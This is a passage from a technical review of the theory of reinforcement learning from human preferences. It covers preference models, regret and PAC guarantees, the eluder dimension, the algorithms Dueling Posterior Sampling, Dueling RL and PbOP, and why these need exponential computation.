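# Computational and Statistical Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences

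## Learning from comparisons, and its three costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. In the standard setting, the program receives a number, the reward, after each action and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Someone has to write the rule that produces the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. Instead of relying on such a rule, reinforcement learning from human preferences has a person pick the better of two attempts at the task, and the program infers from these choices what to aim for.

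*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. They called it preference-based reinforcement learning. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) came later, and the survey treats it as the broader term because it also covers corrections, numerical ratings and advice.

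A program that learns from comparisons needs episodes of interaction with its environment, computing time, and human effort to answer its questions. An algorithm can use very little of one and a prohibitive amount of another. The main theoretical question is whether a single algorithm can keep all three low.

### The decision process

Theorists usually model the task as an episodic Markov decision process, in which each episode lasts a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. At each step the learner is in a state s, takes an action a, and moves to a next state with probabilities P(· | s, a) that depend only on the current state and action. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is called a trajectory. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state at each step, and its value V is its average total reward per episode. By convention, each step's reward is between 0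 and 1, so a trajectory's total reward is between 0 and H.

When the transition probabilities and rewards are known, dynamic programming finds the best policy easily. It starts at the last step, where the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward, and works backwards. At each earlier step, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, which has already been calculated. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this takes about 2,000 multiplications. A problem of that size has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or roughly 10³⁰, so checking them one at a time is infeasible.

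The difficulty begins when the learner does not know the transitions. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a learner can gather data only by exploring, and that it does not know beforehand which states it can reach or how to reach them. It has to try actions that may turn out badly.

### Asking which trajectory is better

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, study a learner that chooses two policies, π⁰ and π¹, in each of T rounds and runs each for one episode, producing trajectories τ⁰ and τ¹. The learner then decides whether to ask a person which trajectory is better. The answer is a single bit, and the learner never sees a reward. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, use the same protocol except that the learner receives an answer every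 round. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, add that the learner must have actually produced the trajectories it shows, because people may struggle to judge synthetic ones, such as random pixels. The learner therefore has to reach a rare situation before it can get feedback on it.

The usual model of the person's answer is

Pr(τ¹ preferred to τ⁰) = Φ(r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰)),

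where r is the hidden total reward of a trajectory and Φ, the link function, is an increasing function equal to ½ at zero. The logistic function Φ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) gives the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which researchers also use when they fit reward models for language models. Under it, two equally good trajectories split the answers evenly. A trajectory that is better by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one that is better by 3 wins about 95%. Only differences enter the formula, so the learner can recover r only up to an added constant. That does no harm, since adding the same constant to every trajectory leaves the best policy unchanged.

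The noise in the answers is useful. Suppose three trajectories have rewards 0, x and 1, and a judge always picks the one with the higher reward. The judge gives the same answers whether x is 0.4 or 0.6, but a learner needs to know which it is to choose between a policy that always produces the middle trajectory and one that produces the best or the worst on a coin flip (value 0.5). Under Bradley-Terry, the learner can work out how far apart the middle and worst trajectories are from how often the middle one wins. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that the answers can fail to determine the best policy when the link function is a sharp step, or when the learner does not know which link function applies.

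Very lopsided comparisons come close to the case of the consistent judge. The learner estimates a probability from the answers and inverts Φ to get a reward difference, so where Φ is nearly flat, a small error in the probability becomes a large error in the reward difference. The logistic curve has slope 0.25 at a difference of 0 and about 0.045 at a difference of 3, so an error of one percentage point in the probability becomes an error of 0.04 in the reward difference at 0 and about 0.22 at 3. Wu and Sun define a constant κ (kappa) as the inverse of the smallest slope of Φ over all possible reward differences, from −H to H. For Bradley-Terry, κ = 2 + eᴴ + e⁻ᴴ, which grows exponentially with the horizon. With total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the straight-line link Φ(x) = (1 + x)/2 has κ = 2.

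### Keeping score

The standard measure of what learning costs is regret, the total value lost by running the chosen policies instead of the best one:

Regret = Σₜ (2V* − V(πₜ⁰) − V(πₜ¹)),

where V* is the value of the best policy. If the best policy is worth 8 and the learner runs policies worth 7 and 5, that round adds 1 + 3 = 4.

Both policies count toward regret because the learner runs both. If only π⁰ counted, the learner could play safe with π⁰ and explore with π¹ without adding to its regret, however badly π¹ performed. Counting both creates a tension. Running the best policy twice minimizes regret, but comparing two near-identical trajectories gives the learner almost no information. A good algorithm has to find two policies that differ enough to be worth comparing, neither of which is bad.

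Chen, Zhong and colleagues instead measure a policy's regret as the probability that the best policy would beat it, minus ½, again summed over both policies. This definition makes sense even when no reward function lies behind the preferences, but its scale is compressed. If the best policy and the policy compared with it each always produce one fixed trajectory, then under Bradley-Terry a shortfall of 1 unit of reward gives a regret of 0.23, and a shortfall of 3 gives only 0.45. Bounds on the two kinds of regret are therefore not directly comparable.

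An alternative to bounding regret is to prove a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which means that with high probability the final policy is within ε of the best, regardless of the regret incurred during learning. Regret bounds convert easily into PAC guarantees. Chen, Chi and colleagues have the learner pick one of its past policies at random, so the expected shortfall of that policy equals the average regret per round. If total regret grows like √T, the average shrinks like 1/√T, and it takes about 1/ε² rounds to reach ε, multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the problem.

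A PAC guarantee converts into a relatively weak regret bound, because a PAC learner may run terrible policies while it explores. If it explores for N of T episodes and then commits to its answer for the rest, its regret is on the order of N during exploration and T/√N afterwards. The best choice of N leaves regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million episodes that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a √T algorithm, ignoring constants. So even a good PAC result guarantees less than a √T regret bound for a system that people use while it is still learning.

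### Episodes, running time and answers

Regret and the number of episodes both measure statistical cost, which is how much experience the learner needs. Computational cost is the algorithm's running time. Query complexity is the number of times a person must compare two trajectories. It is worth measuring separately because human feedback is scarce. Wu and Sun note that OpenAI used about 30,000 pieces of human feedback to train InstructGPT, an early language model tuned on human preferences, while the underlying model was trained on an internet-scale collection of text.

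An algorithm can easily do well on some of these costs and badly on the rest. Running one arbitrary policy forever requires no computation or human feedback, but regret grows in proportion to T. Another option is to run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and ask a person about every trajectory it generates. Wang and colleagues find that this design needs as few episodes as learning from real rewards, but the human workload rises with the number of episodes, and training has to stop at every iteration to wait for an answer.

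Another learner keeps a list of every policy the data have not yet ruled out and always runs the pair of policies whose comparison would be most informative. It can learn from few episodes and few questions, but in the toy problem with 10 states its list starts with 10³⁰ entries.

A learner can also need many episodes even when it needs few answers. Suppose a person wants it to reach the top floor of a building, but the only way up is through a long and particular series of doors. A handful of answers might settle what the goal is, and the learner could still need thousands of episodes to find the route. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) analyses a setting in which M sources label every pair of trajectories. The extra labels reduce the part of the regret due to learning the preferences by a factor of √M, but they don't reduce the part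 due to learning the transitions, because all M labels concern the same two trajectories and so add no information about where actions lead.

### Function classes, confidence sets and optimism

A learner with a small table of states can keep a count for each entry. With millions of states, it will hardly ever see the same one twice, so it has to apply what it learned in some states to others. In function approximation, it does this by searching a class of candidate reward functions or transition models for one that fits the data. Nearly all the guarantees assume that the class contains the true function or model.

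The simplest case with both rewards and transitions is the linear MDP, which Wu and Sun take from a 2020 paper by Jin and colleagues. Each state-action pair has a known list of d numbers, its features φ(s, a). The reward is φ(s, a)·θ for an unknown vector θ, and the transition probability is P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ(s′) for an unknown μ. The expected value of the next state is therefore also linear in φ, whatever value the learner assigns to each state. This means the learner has d coefficients to estimate at each backward step of dynamic programming, however many states there are. A tabular MDP is the special case with one feature per state-action pair. Linearity is a strong assumption, since someone must supply features for which the transitions are linear.

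Such a learner commonly explores by using a confidence set, the set of candidates that still fit the data. Wang and colleagues, for example, keep every reward function whose squared errors on the comparisons so far add up to less than a threshold, chosen so that the true function stays in the set with high probability. An optimistic learner then acts on the most favourable candidate in the set, which can be computationally hard to find. In the simplest setting, a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, the learner adds a bonus to each machine's average payout so far. Chen, Chi and colleagues use a bonus of √(2 log(T²/δ)/N) after N plays, where δ is the allowed probability of error, so machines the learner has barely tried get a larger bonus.

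Optimism limits losses because the chosen policy either performs as well as estimated or produces data that contradict the estimate and shrink the confidence set. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020) shows that, for ordinary rewards, regret is at most twice the sum of all the bonuses, plus a noise term of order √T. It remains to show that the bonuses cannot stay large for long.

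That depends on the function class, and the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures it. A new input x is ε-independent of the inputs xᵢ the learner has already seen if the class contains two functions f and g that nearly agree on the old inputs, with √Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ≤ ε, but differ by at least ε at x. A learner that has fitted all its past data can then still be wrong at x. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is ε′-independent of those before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε.

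For linear functions of d features, the answer is about d, because two linear functions that agree exactly on d linearly independent inputs agree everywhere. Allowing a tolerance ε adds only a logarithmic factor. Chen, Zhong and colleagues give the bound O(d log(LS/ε)) for linear preference models, where L and S bound the sizes of the features and the unknown parameter. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) states the same kind of bound for rewards that are linear in the features of a trajectory.

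Even a very small class can have a large eluder dimension. Take N inputs and the N functions that equal 1 at a single input and 0 elsewhere, together with the function that is always 0. After seeing zeros at N − 1 inputs, the learner still can't tell whether the value at the last input is 0 or 1, so the eluder dimension is N although the class has only N + 1 members. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) shows by a counting argument that no class on N inputs can have a larger eluder dimension.

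With preference feedback, the learner fits a function of two trajectories, and the link function makes it nonlinear. Chen, Zhong and colleagues show that for a linear score passed through a link, their bound on the eluder dimension includes a factor equal to the square of the ratio between the link's steepest and shallowest slopes. For Bradley-Terry that ratio is κ/4, so κ matters even before the learner inverts probabilities.

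These results cover linear functions, generalized linear functions and some kernel methods, all of which are fairly well-behaved classes. Chen, Chi and colleagues judge the existing theory of function approximation to be still far from the deep neural networks used in practice. A bound in terms of eluder dimension is not evidence about a system built on such a network unless someone shows that the network's eluder dimension is small.

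### What counts as efficient

Theorists call one of these algorithms efficient when its statistical cost and number of queries grow polynomially in the feature dimension d, the horizon H and κ, its regret grows more slowly than T, and its running time is polynomial in d, H, T and the number of actions A. Running time depends on A because the algorithm has to compare actions one by one. Theorists deliberately leave out the number of states, though in the tabular case it still enters through d, which is then the number of states times the number of actions. Allowing polynomial dependence on κ is generous, since under Bradley-Terry a bound polynomial in κ is exponential in H.

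Many papers claim oracle-efficiency, which is weaker than polynomial running time. An oracle is a subroutine that the analysis assumes is available, such as a planner, a regression solver or an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. An oracle-efficient algorithm calls it polynomially many times, and each call counts as one step, however long it would really take. Whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time or is only oracle-efficient can depend on the link function. Wu and Sun, for example, estimate rewards by maximum likelihood, picking the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. With the logistic link this is a concave problem, which standard convex programming solves in polynomial time. With some other link functions it may not be concave, and the same algorithm is then efficient only if it is given a solver.

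How useful an oracle-efficient result is therefore depends on how practical its oracle is. Practitioners routinely run regression and planning algorithms, and they have workable approximations for posterior sampling, the oracle Wu and Sun assume for nonlinear models. Some earlier algorithms instead require an oracle that finds, among all pairs of policies, the two whose average features differ most. Dynamic programming does not apply to that search, and Wu and Sun saw no clear way to carry it out.

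## The first guarantees, 2020 to 2022

By 2019 researchers had used comparisons to train programs to play Atari games, control simulated robots and imitate people's driving preferences. But the theory covered little beyond dueling bandits, a one-step version of the problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two slot machines and learns only which one a judge prefers. Longer tasks are harder in two ways. First, the learner can't choose exactly what to compare, as it can in a bandit, because it chooses a policy and the environment partly determines the resulting trajectory. Second, the judge's one-bit answer covers H actions at once, so the learner has to work out which of them influenced the answer. The usual methods for long tasks can't be applied directly, because they estimate an action's value from the rewards that follow it, and this learner never sees a reward.

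### Dueling Posterior Sampling

In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019, conference version 2020), Novoseller, Wei and colleagues gave what they believed was the first regret guarantee for the problem. They assumed that the S states and A actions were few enough to list in a table, that a trajectory's reward was the sum of its per-step rewards, and that the link function was linear.

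Their algorithm keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over the possible transitions and rewards given the data so far. In every round it draws two independent samples from the posterior. Each sample is a complete decision process, so dynamic programming can find its best policy. The learner runs the two policies and receives a preference between their trajectories. While the posterior is wide, the samples differ a lot and the learner explores. As the posterior narrows, both policies approach the best policy for the true process.

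The learner sees every state it passes through, so the algorithm can update its transition estimates by counting. To learn the rewards, it represents each trajectory by a vector x that counts the visits to each of the SA state-action pairs. The trajectory's reward is then r·x, where r is an unknown vector. When two trajectories x and x′ are compared, the algorithm records y = ½ if x′ wins and y = −½ if x wins. Under the linear link, the average of y is proportional to r·(x′ − x), so the algorithm can estimate r by linear regression of the answers on the differences in visit counts. A state-action pair that appears more often in winning trajectories than in losing ones gets a high estimate. The algorithm then samples rewards from a normal distribution centred on the regression estimate and widest in the directions that past comparisons have covered least.

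Novoseller and colleagues prove that regret over N time steps eventually grows no faster than S√(2AN log A). The proof compares the regret in each round with the information gained about which policy is best. If the squared regret per unit of information never exceeds a constant Γ, then regret over K rounds is at most √(Γ·K·I), where I is the total information to be gained. In the toy problem, I is modest because 100 bits are enough to single out one of the 2¹⁰⁰ policies.

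The bound holds only after the transition estimates have converged. This is a real weakness, because the proof puts no limit on how long convergence takes. Novoseller and colleagues argue that a learner should learn transitions much faster than rewards because it observes them directly. That is plausible, but Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, object that convergence could take time exponential in the horizon.

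Each round of the algorithm requires two draws from a distribution over SA numbers and two passes of dynamic programming. This takes polynomial time, although Xu and colleagues found it slow enough to be usable only with a few states. Novoseller and colleagues tested the algorithm 100 times on each of three kinds of simulated task. In the largest, a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, with its position and speed each divided into 10 levels. The algorithm clearly beat an older preference-based method that explores by acting at random, and it was competitive with a learner that saw the true rewards. In one task, where a small reward nearby can distract the learner from a larger one far away, most versions of the algorithm did better with moderately noisy answers than with almost noiseless ones.

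### Finite-time bounds, one state at a time

Xu and colleagues proved a PAC guarantee that holds after a stated number of steps. They counted environment steps and human comparisons separately.

Xu and colleagues first had to define the best policy, since comparisons between policies can form a cycle. Suppose a noiseless judge always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. Policy A produces a reward of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9 with equal chance, policy B produces 0.1, 0.6 or 0.8, and policy C produces 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Then A beats B five times in nine, B beats C five times in nine, and C beats A five times in nine. Xu and colleagues prove that such cycles can occur, and they rule them out by assuming that whenever one policy has a higher value than another from some state, it wins with probability at least ½ plus a constant times the difference in value.

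The straight-line link guarantees this. Bradley-Terry guarantees it when applied to the values of whole policies, but not when applied to individual trajectories with random outcomes. For example, a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing has a value of 2. Against a policy that always pays 1, it loses about 58% of comparisons despite its higher value, because it usually pays nothing, and being ahead by 9 makes it only slightly more likely to be preferred than being ahead by 3.

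With a simulator that can start from any state, their method is dynamic programming that uses comparisons instead of numerical values. At the last step, it runs a dueling bandit algorithm in each state to find the preferred action. At the step before, it compares action a with action a′, following the policy already found after either one. It repeats this back to the first step. An error of about ε/H in each state adds up to at most ε overall. The method needs on the order of H²SA/ε² comparisons, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

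The count is polynomial but still large. Xu and colleagues treat the same state at two different steps as two states, so the toy problem has S = 100, and they scale total reward to lie between 0 and 1. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2 million comparisons, while InstructGPT was trained with about 30,000 pieces of feedback. Their lower bound, SA/ε², gives 20,000, and they do not determine where the required number falls between the two bounds.

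Without a simulator, the learner has to reach each state by acting in the environment. It learns to do this by running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the chosen state and 0 otherwise. Theorists call this reward-free exploration because the learner explores without knowing the task's real reward. Each time it reaches the state, it takes one of the two actions selected by the bandit algorithm and then follows its current policy. After two visits, a person compares what happened from that state onwards, so the method requires someone who can judge partial trajectories.

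Xu and colleagues give two versions of this algorithm. The first keeps the H²SA/ε² comparisons and takes about H³S²A/ε³ steps. The second needs S/H times as many comparisons but reduces this step count by a factor of H/ε. Both step counts also include a term of order S⁴AH³/ε, which outweighs the saving unless ε is below about 1/S. In the toy problem, the second version would therefore need ten times as many comparisons and, at ε = 0.1, save almost no steps.

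This algorithm can also be run in practice. Xu and colleagues tested it on a 4 × 4 grid and on random problems with 20 states, repeating each experiment 32 times. On the random problems, it beat Dueling Posterior Sampling by more than two standard deviations. They note that the comparison isn't quite fair, since Dueling Posterior Sampling aims for low regret and they scored only the final policy. Their method has no regret bound, and because it works through the states one by one, it can't handle a state space too large to list.

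### Scoring whole trajectories

Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, proved a regret bound that holds at every finite time. They also dropped the assumption that a trajectory's reward is a sum over its steps. In their model, each trajectory τ has a known vector φ(τ) of d features and a score φ(τ)·w, where w is unknown. The logistic function of the difference between two trajectories' scores gives the probability that the first is preferred.

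The features can describe the trajectory as a whole. Suppose a person wants a cleaning robot to visit every room and gives no credit for a second visit. The credit for entering the kitchen then depends on where the robot has already been, so no fixed reward for entering it captures this preference. The best policy may have to depend on the whole history, and there are far more such policies. In the toy problem, a policy needs 10 decisions for the last step if it depends only on the current state, but about 5 trillion if it depends on the full history.

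The algorithm fits w by maximum likelihood and discards any policy that another beats by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. Of the rest, it runs the two whose average features differ most in the directions that earlier comparisons covered least.

If the learner already knows the transitions, regret after T rounds is of order d√T, multiplied by factors that depend on κ and on the sizes of the features and weights. The numbers of states and actions do not appear. If it has to learn the transitions, the main theorem gives

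κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)·S√(AdT),

up to logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract has a different expression, without κ.) Pacchiano and colleagues measure regret in score, so the bound is about how good the policies are and not only about how often they would win.

Fitting w is easy, but the paper gives no procedure for finding the pair of policies, which it defines as the maximizer over all remaining pairs. Unlike earlier guarantees, this one did not come with a program that researchers could run on small problems.

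### How PbOP chooses what to compare

All three algorithms depend on a table of states when the transitions are unknown. Chen and colleagues removed that dependence in *Human-in-the-loop* with an algorithm called Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP). It is given a class of candidate transition models and a class of candidate preference functions. Each preference function gives the probability that the first of any two trajectories wins. T(τ¹, τ²) denotes the true preference function and K the number of rounds. PbOP needs no reward function or link function. A candidate preference function only has to satisfy T(τ¹, τ²) + T(τ², τ¹) = 1, so the class can include preferences like those in the cleaning example, and even preferences that no scoring of trajectories could reproduce.

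PbOP begins each round with a least-squares fit of the preferences. It codes each past answer as 1 or 0 and picks the candidate T̂ whose predictions have the smallest total squared error. This recovers probabilities from yes-or-no data because the average minimizes squared error. For example, if the first of two trajectories wins seven times out of ten, the best constant prediction is 0.7.

PbOP then builds a confidence set around T̂. A candidate stays in the set if the squares of its differences from T̂, added up over all the pairs shown so far, come to at most

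β = 8 log(2K·𝒩/δ),

where δ is the allowed probability of failure and 𝒩 is the covering number. The covering number is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within 1/K of one of them everywhere, and it stands in for the size of a class that may be infinite. For 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, β is about 158. By the end, a surviving candidate differs from T̂ by at most 0.13 in root-mean-square terms on the pairs shown. With a million rounds the figure is 0.014.

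Transitions need more care because a next state isn't a number, and one can't regress on it directly. PbOP uses value-targeted regression, a method from a 2020 paper by Ayoub and colleagues, which chooses a function V that assigns every state a number between 0 and 1. Each candidate transition model predicts the average of V at the next state, and the learner compares that prediction with V at the state it reached. In ordinary reinforcement learning, V is the current optimistic estimate of future reward. A preference learner has no such estimate, so PbOP uses whichever V makes the surviving transition models disagree most at the state and action in question. If one model gives a door a 50% chance of opening and another gives it 80%, then a V equal to 1 for "open" and 0 for "shut" makes their predictions differ by the full 0.3. As with the preferences, PbOP uses the squared prediction errors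 to find a best-fitting model P̂ and construct a second confidence set.

The exploration bonuses are the widths of these two sets. The preference bonus for a pair of trajectories is the largest difference between any two surviving candidates' predictions for that pair. The transition bonus for a state and action is the largest disagreement between any two surviving models at that state and action. A trajectory's transition bonus is the sum of the transition bonuses at its steps.

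PbOP next discards policies that are clearly worse than some rival. It keeps a policy π only if, against every other policy π₀, the estimated probability that π wins plus the average bonuses for that comparison is at least ½. It computes both the estimate and the bonuses by simulating trajectories from P̂. For example, a policy with an estimated 42% chance of beating a particular rival passes that comparison if the bonuses total 0.10, but is discarded if they total 0.05.

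PbOP runs the pair of remaining policies with the largest average bonuses, asks the person which trajectory is better, and starts the next round. Early on, the bonuses are large, nearly every policy remains, and the learner explores widely. Later, only policies nearly as good as the best one remain, so exploring among them sacrifices little performance. PbOP thus resolves the conflict between comparing good policies and comparing policies that differ enough to be informative.

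### Why the best policy survives and regret stays small

Chen and colleagues assume that some policy π* beats every other policy π₀ with probability at least ½. Suppose the true preference function T and the true transitions are in their confidence sets, which happens with high probability. Replacing the true transitions with the estimate P̂, one step at a time, changes π*'s probability of winning by at most the transition bonus at each step, so the total change is at most the sum of the two trajectories' transition bonuses. Replacing T with the estimate T̂ changes it by at most the preference bonus. The estimated probability plus the bonuses is therefore still at least ½, which is the condition for keeping a policy.

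The regret bound uses the same comparison in the other direction. If PbOP runs a policy π, then π has passed the test against π*, so the estimated advantage of π* over π is at most the bonuses for that contest. The true advantage exceeds the estimate by at most the same bonuses, so the loss from running π is at most twice those bonuses.

The learner can't compute those bonuses because π* is unknown. But π* is among the surviving policies, and PbOP runs the pair of surviving policies with the largest bonuses, so that pair's bonuses are at least as large as those of (π*, π). Adding up both policies, the regret in a round is at most four times the bonuses of the pair that PbOP ran.

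The remaining step is to show that these bonuses sum to much less than K. In a class of eluder dimension d, the preference bonus for a new pair can exceed ε only about βd/ε² times. The m-th largest bonus is therefore at most about √(βd/m), and the sum over K rounds is at most about 2√(βdK). The transition bonuses behave the same way, except that each trajectory adds H of them.

PbOP maximizes bonuses averaged over trajectories simulated from P̂, but the sum just described is over trajectories from the real environment. The published proof passes from one to the other as if they had the same distribution. Capping the total bonuses at 1 and adding the transition bonuses once more would cover the difference, so the rate in K should still hold.

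### The bounds

With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret of PbOP is at most of order

√(d_P·H·K·log(𝒩_P/δ)) + √(d_T·K·log(𝒩_T/δ)).

Here d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the transition class and the preference class at scale 1/K, and 𝒩_P and 𝒩_T are their covering numbers. The first term comes from learning how the environment works, and the second from learning what the person likes. Neither term contains the number of states or actions.

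The bound has a good rate but large constants. For a preference class with 1,000 members and eluder dimension 10, the constants in the proof make the bound on the second term larger than K, the most any learner could lose, until about half a million rounds have passed. Theorists seldom try to optimize such constants, and a real run might do far better, but the theorem gives no reason to expect good behaviour from a learner limited to 30,000 comparisons.

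Chen and colleagues work out a linear case. For the transitions they use a linear mixture model, P(s′ | s, a) = ψ(s, a, s′)·θ, with known features ψ and an unknown list θ. One instance is an environment that blends several known simulators in unknown proportions. This differs from the linear MDP, where the features describe only the current state and action and the unknown part can vary freely with the next state. In a linear class the eluder dimension and the logarithm of the covering number are both roughly the number of features, so the square roots combine and regret is of order

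d_P√(HK) + d_T√K,

where d_P and d_T now stand for the numbers of features.

They also prove that no algorithm can do much better. The proof uses a different problem, in which the learner runs one policy per episode and gets a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down at the end. A preference algorithm can solve this problem through an adapter that runs both policies it proposes, reports the trajectory with the thumbs-up as the winner, and flips a coin if the ratings are equal. If the trajectories have chances p₁ and p₂ of a thumbs-up, the first one wins with probability (1 + p₁ − p₂)/2, so the comparisons follow a linear link function. Any lower bound for learning from ratings therefore also applies to learning from comparisons. Known results for linear mixture models and linear bandits then give a lower bound of order (d_P + d_T)√K.

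The upper and lower bounds match in the numbers of features and in K, but differ by a factor of √H in the transition term. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the upper bound is the loose one and that a sharper analysis that accounts for how much outcomes vary could remove the factor.

Later work also links ratings and comparisons. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first considers learners that see one reward per episode, then treats comparisons as a weaker form of the same feedback. With a modified loss for fitting the rewards, its algorithm needs about as many samples from comparisons as from episode rewards.

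### Regret in chances of winning

PbOP measures regret in terms of the probability of winning, so it needs no reward function, only a policy π* that no other policy beats. Such a policy can exist even when preferences are circular, provided that a random choice among policies also counts as a policy. In the circle of policies A, B and C, each one loses to another, but picking one of the three at random before each episode ties with all of them.

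When a reward function exists, however, the policy that wins most often may not be the one with the most reward. If a person's answers follow Bradley-Terry and the only choices are the gamble worth 2 and the sure payment of 1, then π* is the sure payment. PbOP would converge to it with vanishing preference regret but collect only half the available reward. This can't happen under a linear link, because the probability of winning is ½ plus a fixed multiple of the difference in value, which makes preference regret proportional to reward regret. If each policy always produces a single trajectory of its own, then ranking policies by preference gives the same order as ranking them by reward under any increasing link.

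Pacchiano and colleagues show that the two kinds of regret agree up to constant factors for the logistic link when features and weights have size at most 1. But they compare two policies by applying the link to the policies' average scores. When people judge actual trajectories, the preference probability is instead the average of the link over those trajectories, and this difference makes the gamble lose. So PbOP's bound guarantees low regret in reward only under further assumptions about the link or the randomness of outcomes.

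### Comparing more than two trajectories

In robotics, running a new trajectory can take more resources than having someone judge it. Chen and colleagues therefore extend PbOP to rounds in which the learner runs n policies and a person compares every pair of the resulting trajectories, giving n(n − 1)/2 answers. The algorithm is nearly the same, but it now fits the preferences to all the answers and picks the n surviving policies whose pairwise bonuses have the largest sum.

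For a fixed number of trajectories, the preference term of the regret falls by a factor of √n, but the transition term does not change, as with labels from several sources. The person has to give n − 1 times as many answers. With n = 10, nine times as many answers reduce the preference term roughly threefold, which is about the usual square-root improvement from more data. The extension covers separate pairwise comparisons, and Chen and colleagues leave open the case in which a person ranks all n trajectories at once.

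They report no experiments with either version. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that PbOP is computationally inefficient and attribute this to the generality of the feedback, which can depend on the whole history of an episode. Even deciding which policies survive requires testing every policy against every other. They suggest looking for an algorithm that is both statistically and computationally efficient in a more restricted setting.

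## Why these algorithms need exponential time

PbOP and Dueling RL both have regret bounds that grow as √T, but neither comes with a practical implementation. Wu and Sun trace this to the feedback, since each answer covers a whole trajectory and concerns two policies at once. The difficulties arise in crediting rewards to individual steps, tracking the surviving policies, choosing which two to compare, and planning when preferences depend on the whole history. A different algorithm can avoid some of these difficulties, but not all.

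### Rewards that belong to no particular step

Suppose a task has two steps and the learner knows that a trajectory's total reward is 1. Wu and Sun point out that the steps could be worth 1 and 0, or 0.5 each. Comparisons give even less information, because they depend only on the difference between two totals.

The ambiguity interferes with exploration, although it would not matter if the learner only had to rank trajectories it had already tried. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner has a separate confidence interval for the reward of each state-action pair. It can take the top of every interval and use dynamic programming to find the best policy for these optimistic rewards. Now suppose two routes have two steps each, every step is worth between 0 and 1, and the learner has followed both routes so often that it knows their totals, 1 and 1.5. Any single step could still be worth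 1, so both routes get an optimistic total of 2. Following them again would never change this, so the learner would have no reason to prefer the better route.

The learner therefore has to be optimistic about totals, considering only reward functions that fit all the observed totals together. If such a function gives one step a high reward, it must give another a low one. Dynamic programming can't enforce this, because it solves the last step before the earlier ones. Wu and Sun state that searching a confidence set of this kind takes time at least exponential in the length of the episode. They give no proof, but an earlier problem without comparisons shows the difficulty more clearly.

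Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied a learner that sees the sum of its rewards after each episode. One of their examples is a self-driving car, where scoring every moment of a drive would take far more work than scoring the drive as a whole. As in Dueling Posterior Sampling, the learner represents a trajectory by a vector d̂ that counts its visits to each state-action pair. The observed total is d̂·r plus noise, so the learner can estimate the rewards r by least squares. It records what it has covered in a matrix A, which starts as a multiple of the identity and grows by d̂d̂ᵀ after every episode. The optimistic policy is the one that maximizes

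d_π·r̂ + l·‖d_π‖_A⁻¹,

where d_π is the vector of policy π's average visit counts, r̂ is the reward estimate and l sets the size of the confidence set. The norm ‖x‖_A⁻¹ = √(xᵀA⁻¹x) is large in directions that past trajectories have covered little.

This formula gives a fixed policy's value under the most favourable reward function in the confidence set, and dynamic programming finds the best policy for a fixed reward function. Choosing the policy and reward function together is difficult. The estimated value d_π·r̂ is a sum over steps but the norm is not, so dynamic programming can't maximize the estimated value and the norm together.

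### A list of 10³⁰ policies

In Dueling RL and PbOP, the surviving policies initially include all A^(SH) deterministic policies, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰ in the toy problem. A computer checking a billion policies per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all once.

The regret bounds don't reflect the exponential running time because they depend on the logarithm of the number of policies. Efroni and colleagues consider an algorithm that treats every policy as a separate action in a linear bandit problem. Its regret would grow with the square root of that logarithm, which is modest in the toy problem, but its running time would grow with the number of policies.

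A learner that knows the transitions can avoid listing every policy by describing each one, including randomized ones, by the probability of each state-action pair at each step. In the toy problem, each description is 200 numbers, and the possible descriptions form a convex set defined by a modest number of linear constraints. When rewards add up over steps, finding the rival that most clearly beats a given policy is then a convex optimization problem, so Dueling RL's test is feasible for one policy at a time.

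But the policies that pass the test do not generally form a convex set. Two policies can both pass while a policy that flips a coin between them fails, because some third policy clearly beats the mixture. Standard convex methods therefore can't search the set of policies that pass, even though they can test each one. Wu and Sun conclude that it is unclear how to maintain such a set efficiently.

### Finding the two most different policies

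Dueling RL picks the pair of surviving policies whose average features differ most. Finding this pair is hard even before the algorithm has ruled out any policies, as a small example shows.

Take a chain of H steps with one state per step. At step h the learner chooses between two actions with features v_h and −v_h, and both lead to the next step. A policy is then a list of signs x₁, …, x_H, each +1 or −1, and its trajectory has features φ = x₁v₁ + … + x_H v_H. The squared length of φ is

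‖φ‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ),

a quadratic function of the signs.

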